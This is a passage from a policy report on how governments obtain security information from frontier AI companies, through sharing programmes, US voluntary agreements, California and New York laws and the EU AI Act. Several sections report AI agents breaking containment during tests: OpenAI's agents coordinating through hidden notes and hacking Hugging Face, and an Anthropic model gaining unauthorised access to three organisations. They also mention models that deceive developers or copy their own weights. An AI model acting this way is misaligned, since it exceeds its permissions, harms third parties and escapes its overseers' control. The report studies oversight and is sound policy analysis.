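The volume of indicators is a poor measure of how well the service is working. Half of the participants left in 2021, but volume fell by less than a fifth. Volume collapsed a year later, when one federal agency that had supplied about 9 million indicators stopped sharing. The agency left because of security concerns, according to SC World's *Federal threat sharing system revival promised by CISA*. The recovery in 2024 also depended heavily on one participant, a cybersecurity company that joined in March and supplied 89% of the indicators in the collection open to all participants.

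AIS costs CISA about $1 million a month to run, which in 2024 came to roughly $114,000 per participant.

The inspector general's reviews give two main reasons for the decline. One is that CISA had no strategy for recruiting and keeping the organisations that supply data, as The Record reported in 2024. The other is the quality of the information shared. DHS OIG (2022) found that CISA had attracted more participants in 2019 and 2020 but had made limited progress in improving the information they received. That information "was not always adequate to identify and mitigate cyber threats", as quoted in Inside Cybersecurity's *DHS Inspector General cites unresolved problems in info-sharing system*.

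CISA largely accepted the point about quality. It explained in *Enabling Threat-Informed Cybersecurity* that it had designed AIS for speed, at a time when many organisations had little threat intelligence. It said commercial products had since met most of that need, and security staff now wanted context and precision more than volume.

The private companies that the inspector general interviewed in the latest review found AIS useful. But the inspector general had asked 135 participants for their views, and only ten replied, none of them federal agencies. Participants who replied probably like the service more than those who didn't.

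### Why companies joined some programmes and left others

AIS had features that people often recommend for information sharing. It was free and fast, and the single agency that ran it could not identify a company to other parts of the government without the company's consent. CRISP charges a fee and puts a device on the company's network, yet it grew while AIS shrank. Low cost, speed and anonymity are evidently not enough to keep companies in a programme.

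The programmes differed most clearly in what companies got back. CRISP participants learned about Volt Typhoon months before the public did, and DC3 members receive free forensic work and data they mostly couldn't buy. By contrast, AIS participants received millions of indicators with little explanation, while commercial alternatives improved.

Even useful threat information has little value if it arrives after the attack, and secrecy can delay it. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, described long-standing barriers to sharing this information. It also described plans by CISA and other agencies to make it easier to declassify the parts of an indicator that companies could use.

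Trust seems to depend on personal contact as well as rules. CRISP's participants can talk to the analysts who study their data, and DC3 arranges for its analysts to meet its members' analysts. AIS, by contrast, mostly connected machines. Its largest federal contributor left because of security concerns, which suggests that participants also judge how well the recipient can protect what they send.

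There is less evidence for a single contact point. Mitch and colleagues recommend that one federal agency lead the government's dealings with AI companies, because the people they interviewed found the number of agencies confusing. E-ISAC and DC3 each give companies a single contact. But CISA alone operated AIS, so a single contact point cannot make up for a service that companies don't value.

Voluntary sharing may depend more on outside pressure than its name suggests. NERC enforces compulsory standards on electricity companies, and the Defense Department can put reporting duties in its contracts. Companies in both industries need security staff and incident procedures anyway, so joining a voluntary programme adds less work. Pressure seems to achieve little when ignoring it has no consequences. In January 2016 a White House memorandum told federal agencies to participate actively in Automated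 Indicator Sharing (AIS), but the number of federal participants fell from 52 in 2020 to 18 in 2024.

CRISP and DC3 offered valuable information to companies that were already under pressure to improve their security. AIS offered less valuable information, and most of its participants faced no comparable pressure to use it. There are too few programmes to tell how much each factor contributed, or whether better indicators alone would have saved AIS.

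### Would AI companies share in the same way?

AI companies could probably exchange information about attacks in much the same way. Mitch and colleagues note that leading developers already share information about threats and vulnerabilities through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Rivalry need not prevent this, since DC3's members include direct competitors, who can share through the government without revealing their names to each other. The proposed AI-ISAC would build on the same idea.

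Companies can do much less with information about another company's weaknesses than with information about attacks. If hackers attack one utility from a particular internet address, every other utility can block that address. But if Larkfield reports that it has let two people read its model weights without completed background checks, it reveals a vulnerability without making any other AI company safer. The usual bargain, in which each member shares a little and receives what everyone else has shared, therefore doesn't work for most of a security report, and the government would have to offer companies something else in return.

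Existing guidance for AI companies mostly covers attacks. CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (2025) has a checklist for voluntarily reporting an incident or vulnerability. It covers how the company detected the problem, which models and systems were affected, what the attacker did and whether the company has fixed it. A company could complete the whole checklist without revealing how many people can reach its weights or how often its testers steal them. The playbook also warns that the protections in the 2015 Sharing Act apply only to threat indicators and defensive measures, as the law defines them, which might exclude much of a security report.

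A version of CRISP for AI companies would avoid some of the problems with written reports. The sensors would collect data continuously, so the government could learn of an intrusion even if the company had not noticed it or did not want to describe it. Analysts could also see when a foreign group was trying the same methods against several companies. But they would learn little from traffic on a company's ordinary network about background checks, or about whether an expert had reviewed a change to a model's training. Companies would also have good reason to keep the sensors off the isolated networks that the highest security levels require, because any new connection is a possible way in for attackers.

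Sharing is also harder because there are few leading AI companies. DC3 can hide one contractor among 1,300, but anonymity would protect an AI developer much less. Comparisons like those E-ISAC provides would also reveal too much. If three AI companies each reported how many people could read their weights, and each received the average, any of them could multiply the average by three and subtract its own figure to get the combined total for its two rivals. If one rival had published its number, the company could then work out the other's.

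A small group is also vulnerable to departures. AIS lost most of its volume when one agency left, and a programme with five AI companies would lose a fifth of its members if one withdrew. The company most likely to withdraw might be one whose security had just got worse.

The small number of AI companies also makes some things easier. CRISP needed years and a subsidy to reach utilities that serve 90% of customers, whereas a handful of agreements could cover most of the companies that build the most capable models, and these companies can afford to take part. The official who received their reports could also know each security team personally, which would be impossible with 1,300 contractors.

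The government has less commercial influence over AI companies than over defence contractors, because leading AI companies earn most of their money from private customers. Mitch and colleagues considered a scheme that would make good security a condition of selling AI to federal agencies. They expected it to affect only developers that wanted government business, and warned that strict requirements could deter some of them.

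The most promising model for voluntary security reports is therefore DC3's free assessment. A contractor that accepts one reveals weaknesses to the government, but it immediately benefits by learning what to fix. The government could similarly offer AI companies tests they cannot easily buy, such as the test of a foreign-backed insider that Larkfield could not staff. If the NSA supplied a team, both Larkfield and the government would learn whether the company's defences could withstand such an insider, and the government would not have to rely on Larkfield's description. The government could also offer to vet staff in return for accurate figures on who has access to the weights.

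How well this would work is uncertain. Kalka does not report how many contractors have taken an assessment, and a contractor that takes one reveals much less than an AI company would by letting government testers near its most valuable models. Companies could also choose when to ask for a test, and those with the most to hide could decline. The government would learn useful information about the companies that accepted help, but it could not assume that the others were equally secure. The US government has relied on compulsory inspection in nuclear power and chemicals, where it wants to know about every dangerous site.

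## Using voluntary agreements: the American arrangements

The federal government has so far relied on voluntary arrangements with AI companies. Most help officials learn what a model can do. Only one, which President Trump ordered in June 2026, deals directly with how companies protect their models.

| Arrangement | What officials could learn | Security measures |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments (2023) | Whatever companies chose to share about managing AI risks | Companies promised to protect weights, but not to report how |
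| CAISI agreements (2024 and 2026) | The capabilities of new models, including some unreleased ones | Absent from the published terms |
| Pre-release review (June 2026) | The cyber capabilities of a model close to release | Perhaps, through access logs |
| Cybersecurity clearinghouse (June 2026) | Flaws in software that many organisations use | Outside its remit |
| Security partnerships (June 2026) | Weaknesses that joint tests reveal, and details of staff for vetting | The main subject |
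| Joint commitment (September 2026) | Unclear | Company boards receive the reports |

### The promises of 2023

*Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, a White House fact sheet from July 2023, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as the first companies to sign up. They promised to protect unreleased model weights by investing in cybersecurity and in safeguards against insiders. Separately, they promised to share information with each other, governments, civil society and academics about managing AI risks. Neither promise obliged a company to tell the government how it guarded its weights.

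Nine more companies signed later. Academic researchers then scored all 16 on what they had publicly disclosed about keeping their promises. The average score for weight security was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero, so the other five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) must have averaged a little over 50%. These scores measure disclosure, so a company with a low score may have guarded its weights well without saying so. Meta, which scored zero, was also giving away the weights of its main models, so it had less to protect. Still, a general promise to share information produced very little about security that an outsider could check.

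### The CAISI agreements

In 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic made more specific agreements with the Commerce Department office that became CAISI, giving the government access to each company's major new models before and after release. The agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. It had also renegotiated the two older agreements, which now "reflect updated MOUs" (memoranda of understanding), a spokesperson told Axios (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026).

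Companies share a good deal under these agreements. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the announcement of the May agreements, says that developers frequently provide versions of their models with reduced or no safeguards so that evaluators can see what the models could do if misused. Evaluators from other agencies may take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models.

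The government therefore learns from CAISI's tests that certain internal models exist and how dangerous they are. This helps officials see which company's weights most need protecting. But the announcement doesn't mention who can access those weights, how companies vet their staff, or what happened when testers last tried to break in. According to the announcement, the agreements support "information-sharing", which an unpublished clause could extend to security measures. The only purposes given for the sharing are better products and an understanding of AI capabilities and foreign competition.

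CAISI does have a role in security, but information mostly flows from it to companies. The centre develops guidelines for securing AI systems and helps industry write voluntary standards, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the web page for CAISI under its new name. CAISI may not find out whether a company follows the guidelines.

A break-in by OpenAI's own agents shows that this kind of agreement can leave the government unaware of security warnings raised inside a company. The agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI's researchers traced the incident back to early May 2026. Agents evaluating an unreleased model had begun leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository, and later used the notes to share partial exploits and divide up work, according to Nolan (2026), in *Washington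 is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*. OpenAI staff had raised security concerns months before the hack, and the company ignored them, according to a New York Times report summarised by Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. OpenAI had an agreement with CAISI throughout, but no published term required the company to pass on such warnings, and even a perfect test of the model's hacking skills would not have revealed them.

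Meta was not among the five companies that CAISI named in May. In August, Meta became the third major developer, after OpenAI and Anthropic, to disclose that one of its models had broken into another company's systems during a safety test.

### Pre-release review under Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. Section 3 sets up a voluntary process. An earlier draft had proposed 90 days of mandatory testing, according to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*.

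1. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA develop a classified set of tests for advanced cyber capabilities, along with the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask whether a model it is still developing meets the threshold. The NSA's director decides, after consulting CISA's director and White House officials.
3. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.
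4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The order also rules out using section 3 to create a mandatory licence or permit for developing or releasing a model.

The order makes the government's access subject to "appropriate confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider-risk, and intellectual-property protection", and to rules on use and nondisclosure. These conditions protect the company's model while officials have access to it. A security report would cover several of the same subjects, but the conditions concern the agency's staff and computers. An agency could meet all of them and still know nothing about the security of the company's staff and computers.

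The timing suits internal models poorly because the 30 days count back from a release. A 30-day review of Claude Mythos Preview would have started on 8 March 2026, after 12 days of internal use. With GPT-4, the government would have waited about five months. If a company never releases a model, the 30 days have no date to count back from. The developer could still ask for a designation earlier, and the NSA would then at least know that the model existed.

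The threshold also depends only on cyber capabilities. A model that was unusually good at biology or AI research might fall below it, even though a foreign government would have strong reasons to steal that model too.

Officials could still learn something about security during a review. The Congressional Research Service expects participating companies to face "more probing questions" about model architecture, training data and the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its faults. A company could also volunteer information about its defences, though the order gives officials no particular reason to ask for it.

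### The unpublished framework

The agencies finished the detailed framework within about two months, and on 4 August officials went through it at the White House with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. Nolan reports that the companies agreed to it. According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, the White House does not plan to publish it, and companies that weren't invited don't know what it contains. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on 10 September that it was still unpublished. Outsiders know about it only through unnamed people who attended the meetings or heard about them.

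Axios' *Scoop* gives the fullest account of the framework, which defines a covered frontier model as a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities that poses a national security risk. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". During the 30-day review, the models would be kept in "high-security environments" with detailed logs of who used them, and "employees would be limited from accessing models".

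Axios does not say whose employees the phrase refers to. Nolan takes it to mean the company's own staff, who would lose some access to the model while the government examined it. If that is right, this is the only known term in the framework that changes how a company handles an internal model. It would reduce the risk from insiders for up to a month, but possibly only after many more people had used the model for several months. It would also hamper a company that relied on the model for research, which is a reason to submit models late or not at all. The phrase might instead refer to government employees, in which case the term would not change security inside the company.

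The same uncertainty affects the logs. If they cover the company's own servers and officials can read them, officials could count the people who used the model each day and check whether any were contractors. These counts would be close to the access figures in a security report, and less prone to error because software would record each use automatically. If the logs cover only a copy in a government facility, officials would learn from them about the government's own insiders.

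Officials asked companies to submit models that were as close to release as possible. That makes sense if the aim is to test what customers will get, but it excludes early versions and models without safeguards. CAISI already tests some models without safeguards, so the government may still see those, but under a different agreement and through a different office.

The framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download, and expressly leaves them unrestricted after release. Theft stops mattering once a company has published the weights, but until then an open model needs much the same protection as a closed one. Sabotaging its training would do at least as much harm as sabotaging a closed model's, because the company could not recall the copies that people had downloaded.

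### The cybersecurity clearinghouse

Section 2 of the same order directed the Treasury to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse within 30 days, with the NSA, CISA and willing companies. AI models can now find software flaws faster than people can fix them. The clearinghouse is meant to stop organisations from duplicating each other's searches, confirm that reported flaws are real, and decide which to fix first. The Treasury made no specific request to fund it in the 2027 financial year, according to the Congressional Research Service, so it may be short of money.

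An AI company taking part would report flaws in other people's software but would not have to describe its own defences. The clearinghouse also would not know which AI companies used a flawed product to guard their weights, so it could not warn them first unless the government also had security reports.

### Partnerships on security

Three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Most of it concerns how the military and intelligence agencies buy and use AI. Section 4(c) gave the Defense and Energy Departments, the director of national intelligence and the NSA 120 days, until 3 October, to form partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" that would help secure the most advanced American AI. The partnerships may include:

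- sharing threat intelligence
- joint exercises in which testers attack AI systems
- help with vetting staff
- security research that companies could not do alone
- better physical and cyber security for data centres
- technical support like that for defence contractors

Government Executive (2026) describes the aim as security protocols to stop anyone from stealing, copying or compromising the models.

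This is very close to what DC3 offers defence contractors. Several of these services need information from companies, although the memorandum doesn't ask for reports. The government cannot vet people without knowing who they are, and it would have to learn how a company protects a data centre to improve that protection. In a joint exercise, officials would see whether testers reached the weights.

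Section 4(c) does not specify what a company must reveal in return, who may keep the information, or how often the partners should meet. It also does not require agencies to publish what they set up, so outsiders would struggle to tell a thorough partnership from one that consists of a single briefing a year. Small Wars Journal mentions one possible forerunner, an arrangement between the NSA and Anthropic under which AI specialists with clearances help test and harden commercial models for national security work. Hardening a model for the government's use is a different job from securing the servers where the company keeps its weights.

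### Changes in the autumn

The newest arrangement is the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it after meeting Trump at the White House on 29 September. They agreed to internal controls that monitor their models' capabilities and alignment and prevent the models from hacking other systems. Outside assessors would examine the controls, and a committee of each company's board would review internal progress reports. According to Duball, the White House announced no means of enforcement, though Trump called the commitment "morally binding".

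The commitment covers model containment, which scales based on theft leave out. An outside assessor would also be a better source than a company's own description. But the progress reports go to the board. In November the administration had still not said how it would monitor what companies did, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). If the government asked for a copy of each assessment, it would have regular evidence about containment at six companies.

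On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, infrastructure operators and civil society, as Geller (2026) reported in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*. A month later CISA was still absent from public discussion of the group, according to Geller's *As the White House touts its AI task force* (2026). The group could help companies know whom to call, but NIST still describes CAISI as industry's primary point of contact.

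### Speed and candour

Voluntary arrangements are quick to set up. Officials presented the August framework to companies 63 days after Trump signed the order. Congress has been slower: a House committee considered a bill in June that would give CAISI a basis in law, but a broader bill was still an unintroduced draft, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, written in July. At the end of September, Trump still opposed federal legislation and Congress was at an impasse. For now, the federal government will mostly have to ask companies to share information about their security measures voluntarily.

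One argument for voluntary agreements is that companies tell officials more when they choose to talk. The best evidence for this is CAISI's record, since companies gave it models without safeguards when nobody forced them to. This openness may not extend to security. A company can be proud of a model so capable that the government wants to test it, but it has much less reason to volunteer that its own testers managed to steal the weights, or that three contractors have access to them. None of the arrangements has publicly shown that companies will be equally open about their failures.

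Companies also decide whether to take part, which model and version to submit, and when. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline or if the criteria are too narrow. With security, the gaps would probably be at the companies with the most to hide. Officials sometimes hear about a company from others. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Amazon took its concerns about safety at Anthropic to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. But that depends on another company knowing about a problem and wanting to report it.

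Either side can withdraw, and so far the government has been the less steady partner. In May 2026 the Commerce Department removed the description of CAISI's three new agreements from its website without explanation. In June, officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. One director lasted four days, and in November CAISI had no permanent leader. Executive orders are not much more durable. President Biden signed one on AI in October 2023, and President Trump rescinded it on his first day back in office, less than 15 months later. A company that gives officials a list of its weaknesses has to consider who will hold that list after a reorganisation or an election.

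### How voluntary is it?

The government can put strong pressure on the same companies it invites to cooperate. In June the Commerce Department imposed export controls, which restrict supplying a technology to foreigners, on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, and Anthropic had to take them offline. The administration also delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. Executive Order 14409 says that nothing in section 3 authorises mandatory preclearance, but the process may still feel mandatory to a company waiting for its model to be approved. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI cybersecurity order* (2026), calls the order a voluntary framework with "mandatory implications".

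NSPM-11 adds pressure through contracts. It directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. One policy is that no company should be able to disable an AI system that the armed forces depend on. Refusing a security partnership is not a ground for losing a contract, but a company already in dispute with the Defense Department might think it unwise to refuse.

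Pressure can get companies to take part without making them candid. CAISI appears to have tested Anthropic's model a few days before the model went offline. Transformer's account suggests that the tests had little influence on the decision to take it offline, which came out of a struggle between presidential advisers and business leaders. Other companies could still conclude that cooperating had not protected Anthropic. If officials could use Larkfield's failed security test against it when deciding whether it may sell its next model abroad, Larkfield would have good reason to run fewer tests or describe the results vaguely.

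A regulatory-use bar would reduce this fear by forbidding the government from using information shared for security purposes to penalise the company that shared it. The order's rules on "use" of what companies provide could include something similar. But the order states that it creates no rights enforceable against the government. If officials broke such a promise, a company could not rely on the order in court, so a firmer promise would need a basis in law.

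Voluntary agreements work best when the company wants something from the government, so the security partnerships are the most promising of these arrangements. But an offer of help gives a company little reason to send the same figures every quarter, including the bad quarters, and officials cannot make a reluctant company answer under these agreements. California, New York and the European Union have tried to get regular answers by making some reports compulsory.

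## Using legal duties: California, New York and the European Union

California and New York require large AI companies to report regularly on the risks of using their internal models. The European Union requires companies to protect their most capable models, and in 2026 it began asking them how they do so.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | SB 53 | RAISE Act | AI Act, with a voluntary Code of Practice |
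| Status | In force | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | European AI Office |
| Regular reports | Summaries of internal-use risk, normally every three months | The same | How companies use and protect each model, if they signed the Code |
| Deadline for incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 2 to 15 days under the Code |
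| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of annual turnover |

### California's SB 53

California enacted Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. Most of its duties fall on "large frontier developers", which are companies that have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

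*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the law's text in the AGORA database of AI laws, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must cover "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer", whether by insiders or outsiders. It must also explain how the company manages the risks of using its own models, and how it reviews its safeguards before using a model extensively in-house.

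These requirements cover both theft and sabotage, but officials learn little more from the framework than the public does. A company can leave out details that would endanger its cybersecurity if it describes and justifies the omission and keeps the full version for five years, and SB 53 doesn't require it to send that version to the state. Delaney and colleagues point out that neither California nor New York sets a minimum standard for the framework, so a company could comply by accurately describing weak security.

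Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a separate, confidential summary of any assessment they make of the catastrophic risk from using their models in-house. The summary is due "every three months or pursuant to another reasonable schedule" that the company chooses. An earlier version of the bill would have made companies publish these assessments, according to an analysis for the state Legislature.

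A company could write this summary without mentioning theft. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. If spies stole a model and used it to assist human hackers who directed every attack, the damage would fall outside this definition. The definition includes risks from storing a model, so a company might assess the danger of terrorists stealing the weights to make a biological weapon. But the summary only has to cover internal use, and storing a model is arguably not using it.

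SB 53 also requires every frontier developer, large or small, to report a "critical safety incident" to the office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, which could be the police instead of the office.

Under SB 53, the theft of model weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If a foreign government copied Larkfield's best internal model and used it for research, nobody would be hurt, at least at first, so Larkfield would not have to tell California. The two known break-ins at Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026 would probably not count either, since neither is known to have involved stolen weights or an injury. Some containment failures might count, because SB 53 has a separate category for models that deceive their developer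 to get round its controls. That category requires no injury, but the deception must show a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Late changes to the bill help explain this gap. They limited some kinds of incident to cases that cause actual harm, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly, and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. Every company that can be fined has revenue above $500 million, so a single fine is always less than 0.2% of its annual revenue.

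Employees could tell officials some of what companies don't have to report. SB 53 protects staff responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents if they tell the state attorney general or a federal authority that their company has broken the law. A company breaks the law if it fails to follow its own framework. If Larkfield had promised that two people would approve every use of its weights, and then quietly dropped the rule, someone on its security team could report that. The protection would not cover Larkfield's three contractors, because lawmakers removed contractors from it.

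### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, but complained that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, explains that amendments signed on 27 March 2026 brought the Act into line with SB 53. The two laws now have the same size thresholds, the same definition of a critical safety incident, and nearly the same list of subjects for the framework to cover. New York's law therefore has the same gap for stolen weights.

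The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, gives officials more control than California's in several ways:

- A company must report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that it happened.
- A company that wants to report less often than every three months needs the state's agreement. In California it only has to inform the state.
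- A large developer must register before it develops or runs a frontier model in New York, renew the registration every two years, and pay a share of the office's costs.
- The office can pass summaries of internal-use risk to other government bodies. SB 53 expressly allows this only for reports of incidents and reports from employees.

Registration would give officials one fact that matters for security, which is who owns a privately held company. The company must name everyone who owns at least 5% of it, or did in the past five years. Mitch and colleagues found no explicit standard for vetting AI companies' investors, but officials could at least use the ownership list to decide whom to look into.

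The office can also make rules, including new reporting requirements that would "facilitate safety and transparency", and it decides what goes on the registration form. It could probably ask every large developer for something like Larkfield's quarterly return without new legislation, though a company might challenge a rule that went far beyond the rest of the Act.

The RAISE Act covers only models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York. It might not cover an internal model that a company built and ran entirely in California, unless staff in a New York office used the model.

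### The EU's AI Act and Code of Practice

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act applies to companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act classes as having "systemic risk". These companies must assess and reduce the risks, protect the model and its physical infrastructure adequately, and report serious incidents without undue delay. Unlike the two American laws, the AI Act requires companies to be secure as well as to describe their security, although "adequately" is open to wide interpretation.

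The Code of Practice explains how companies can comply. It binds only companies that have signed it, and others have to show in some other way that they meet the Act's requirements. Delaney and colleagues identify several parts that bear on internal models and security:

- **Measure 7.1** requires companies to tell the AI Office how they have used a model and expect to use it, including any part it plays in building, overseeing or testing other models.
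- **Measure 7.3** requires "a description of all security mitigations implemented".
- **Measure 9.3** requires them to report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity.
- **Appendix 4.4** requires them to protect against insider threats, including a model that copies its own weights out of the company or commits sabotage.

Measure 7.3 comes closest of these rules to requiring a security report, but a company can describe its security measures without saying how well they work. Larkfield could truthfully list background checks and break-in tests without disclosing that two people had skipped the checks and that its testers had stolen the weights.

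Lawyers disagree about whether the EU's rules cover models that a company uses only in-house. Those who think they do argue that Article 55 includes risks from developing a model, which a company can do without ever selling it. The Code also defines use as "use of the model by the Signatory or other actors", and it lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of risk. Companies are likely to use that ability mainly on internal projects.

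The AI Act may not cover internal models, because it exempts research activities and, as Delaney and colleagues note, does not specify whether internal use is in scope. A voluntary code cannot settle what the Act covers. If internal models are excluded, the Commission could still ask how a company protects a model it sells in Europe, but the company could refuse to answer the same question about a stronger, unreleased model, which a thief might want most.

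### The Commission's questions in 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, and that month it sent its first formal requests for information, which companies have to answer. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* explains that if a company ignores a request, the Commission can send another and then fine the company for not replying. The Commission can also evaluate models, ask for specific changes, and fine a company up to 3% of its annual turnover for breaking the rules.

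Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv that the August requests were mainly about how companies stop people or AI from stealing a model. The requests also covered physical protection and how much access companies give to outside evaluators. She did not name the recipients, but said that some developers received no request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them.

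In October the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had broken out of test environments during the summer, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Drawing on the same reporting, *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) adds that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. This is the best evidence so far that officials sometimes need legal powers to get the details they want, although it is second-hand and does not specify what was missing.

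A panel of independent scientists helped to write the questions. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published in November, describes what the two companies had to answer:

- every instance in which a model had breached containment
- whether the breaches affected the EU
- what the companies had since changed in their risk assessments and their safety and security practices

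The first question covers even breaches that a company has never disclosed.

The Commission has not yet opened a formal investigation. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that it could do so that month or in January (cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A spokesperson said the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies. People familiar with the matter thought the breaches could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. In October, legal experts had questioned whether the Act covered the incidents, because both happened during tests. A formal case could therefore help settle whether the EU can demand information about internal models.

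Reporting of incidents in the EU has also been uneven. In September, a Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that OpenAI had filed no formal report on a security incident known as "RubyGems". The AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. The Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch (2026) considers the Hugging Face hack reportable but warns that future incidents may not be.

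### RAND's four models

Governments could require much more than reports. Mitch and colleagues examined seven American security regimes, in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and used them to sketch four ways of improving security at AI companies.

| Model | How it would work | Security | Compliance | Burden on companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | Congress creates a regulator, which sets security standards and enforces them | High | High | Heavy |
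| Authorisation for federal use | Developers must meet security standards to sell AI to federal agencies | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | An industry body sets standards and certifies companies that volunteer | Medium-low | Medium-low | Light |
| Self-regulation with government help | Companies choose their own practices and accept help in particular areas | Low | Low | Light |

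Under government-enforced standards, a company would register its high-risk models, assess its own security and submit a plan for approval. It would then send quarterly risk reports and accept audits, inspections and break-in tests by government hackers. The regulator could fine the company, publicise its failures or suspend its operations. Mitch and colleagues think that, of the four approaches, only government-enforced standards have much chance of enforcing defences against foreign states.

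The ratings are informed guesses about schemes that nobody has tried on AI companies, though the seven existing regimes give them some support. Mitch and colleagues found that a regime needs a capable organisation to lead it, security requirements, ways to check compliance, and penalties. They also found that a regime works less well when any of these is weak.

SB 53 falls outside all four models because it makes companies report on their security without requiring any particular level of security. California has an office to receive reports and can impose modest fines, but it has no security requirements and no routine checks. The EU has all four elements on paper, though the requirements may be the weakest because the Act's standard is so general.

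### Proposals for a federal law

Congress has not passed anything like government-enforced standards. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined legislation that would regulate his own company and others. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposes requiring risk assessments and outside testing, placing evaluators inside AI companies, and letting the government block risky training. A company that had built a much stronger model would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one.

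Evaluators inside a company could learn things months before they appeared in a quarterly return, such as a sudden rise in the number of people using an internal model. But they would need instructions to look at security, because someone sent to study a model's behaviour might never ask who can copy its weights. They would also add slightly to the company's risk from insiders.

Amodei's waiting period would suit internal models better than the 30-day review under the June 2026 executive order, which counts back from a model's release. The waiting period would start whether or not the company planned to sell the model, so officials could ask for a security report before the model began some of its most sensitive work.

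David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. The phrase usually means that established companies shape the rules to suit themselves, often at the expense of smaller rivals. The objection has some force, because Anthropic could pay for evaluators and withstand delays more easily than a start-up could. Mitch and colleagues also warn that overly strict security requirements could create barriers for small companies, slow innovation and harm American competitiveness. The concern about competitiveness is weaker for security than for most regulation, since a foreign competitor gains a great deal from a model that it can steal.

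Exempting small companies would answer part of the objection, but it could also exempt a well-funded start-up that had almost no revenue because it kept all its models internal. Under SB 53, such a company would not count as a large developer, so it would not have to publish a framework or send quarterly summaries. It would have to report critical incidents, but the Act sets no fine for a small developer that fails to do so. A threshold based on computing power or spending would suit internal models better than one based on revenue.

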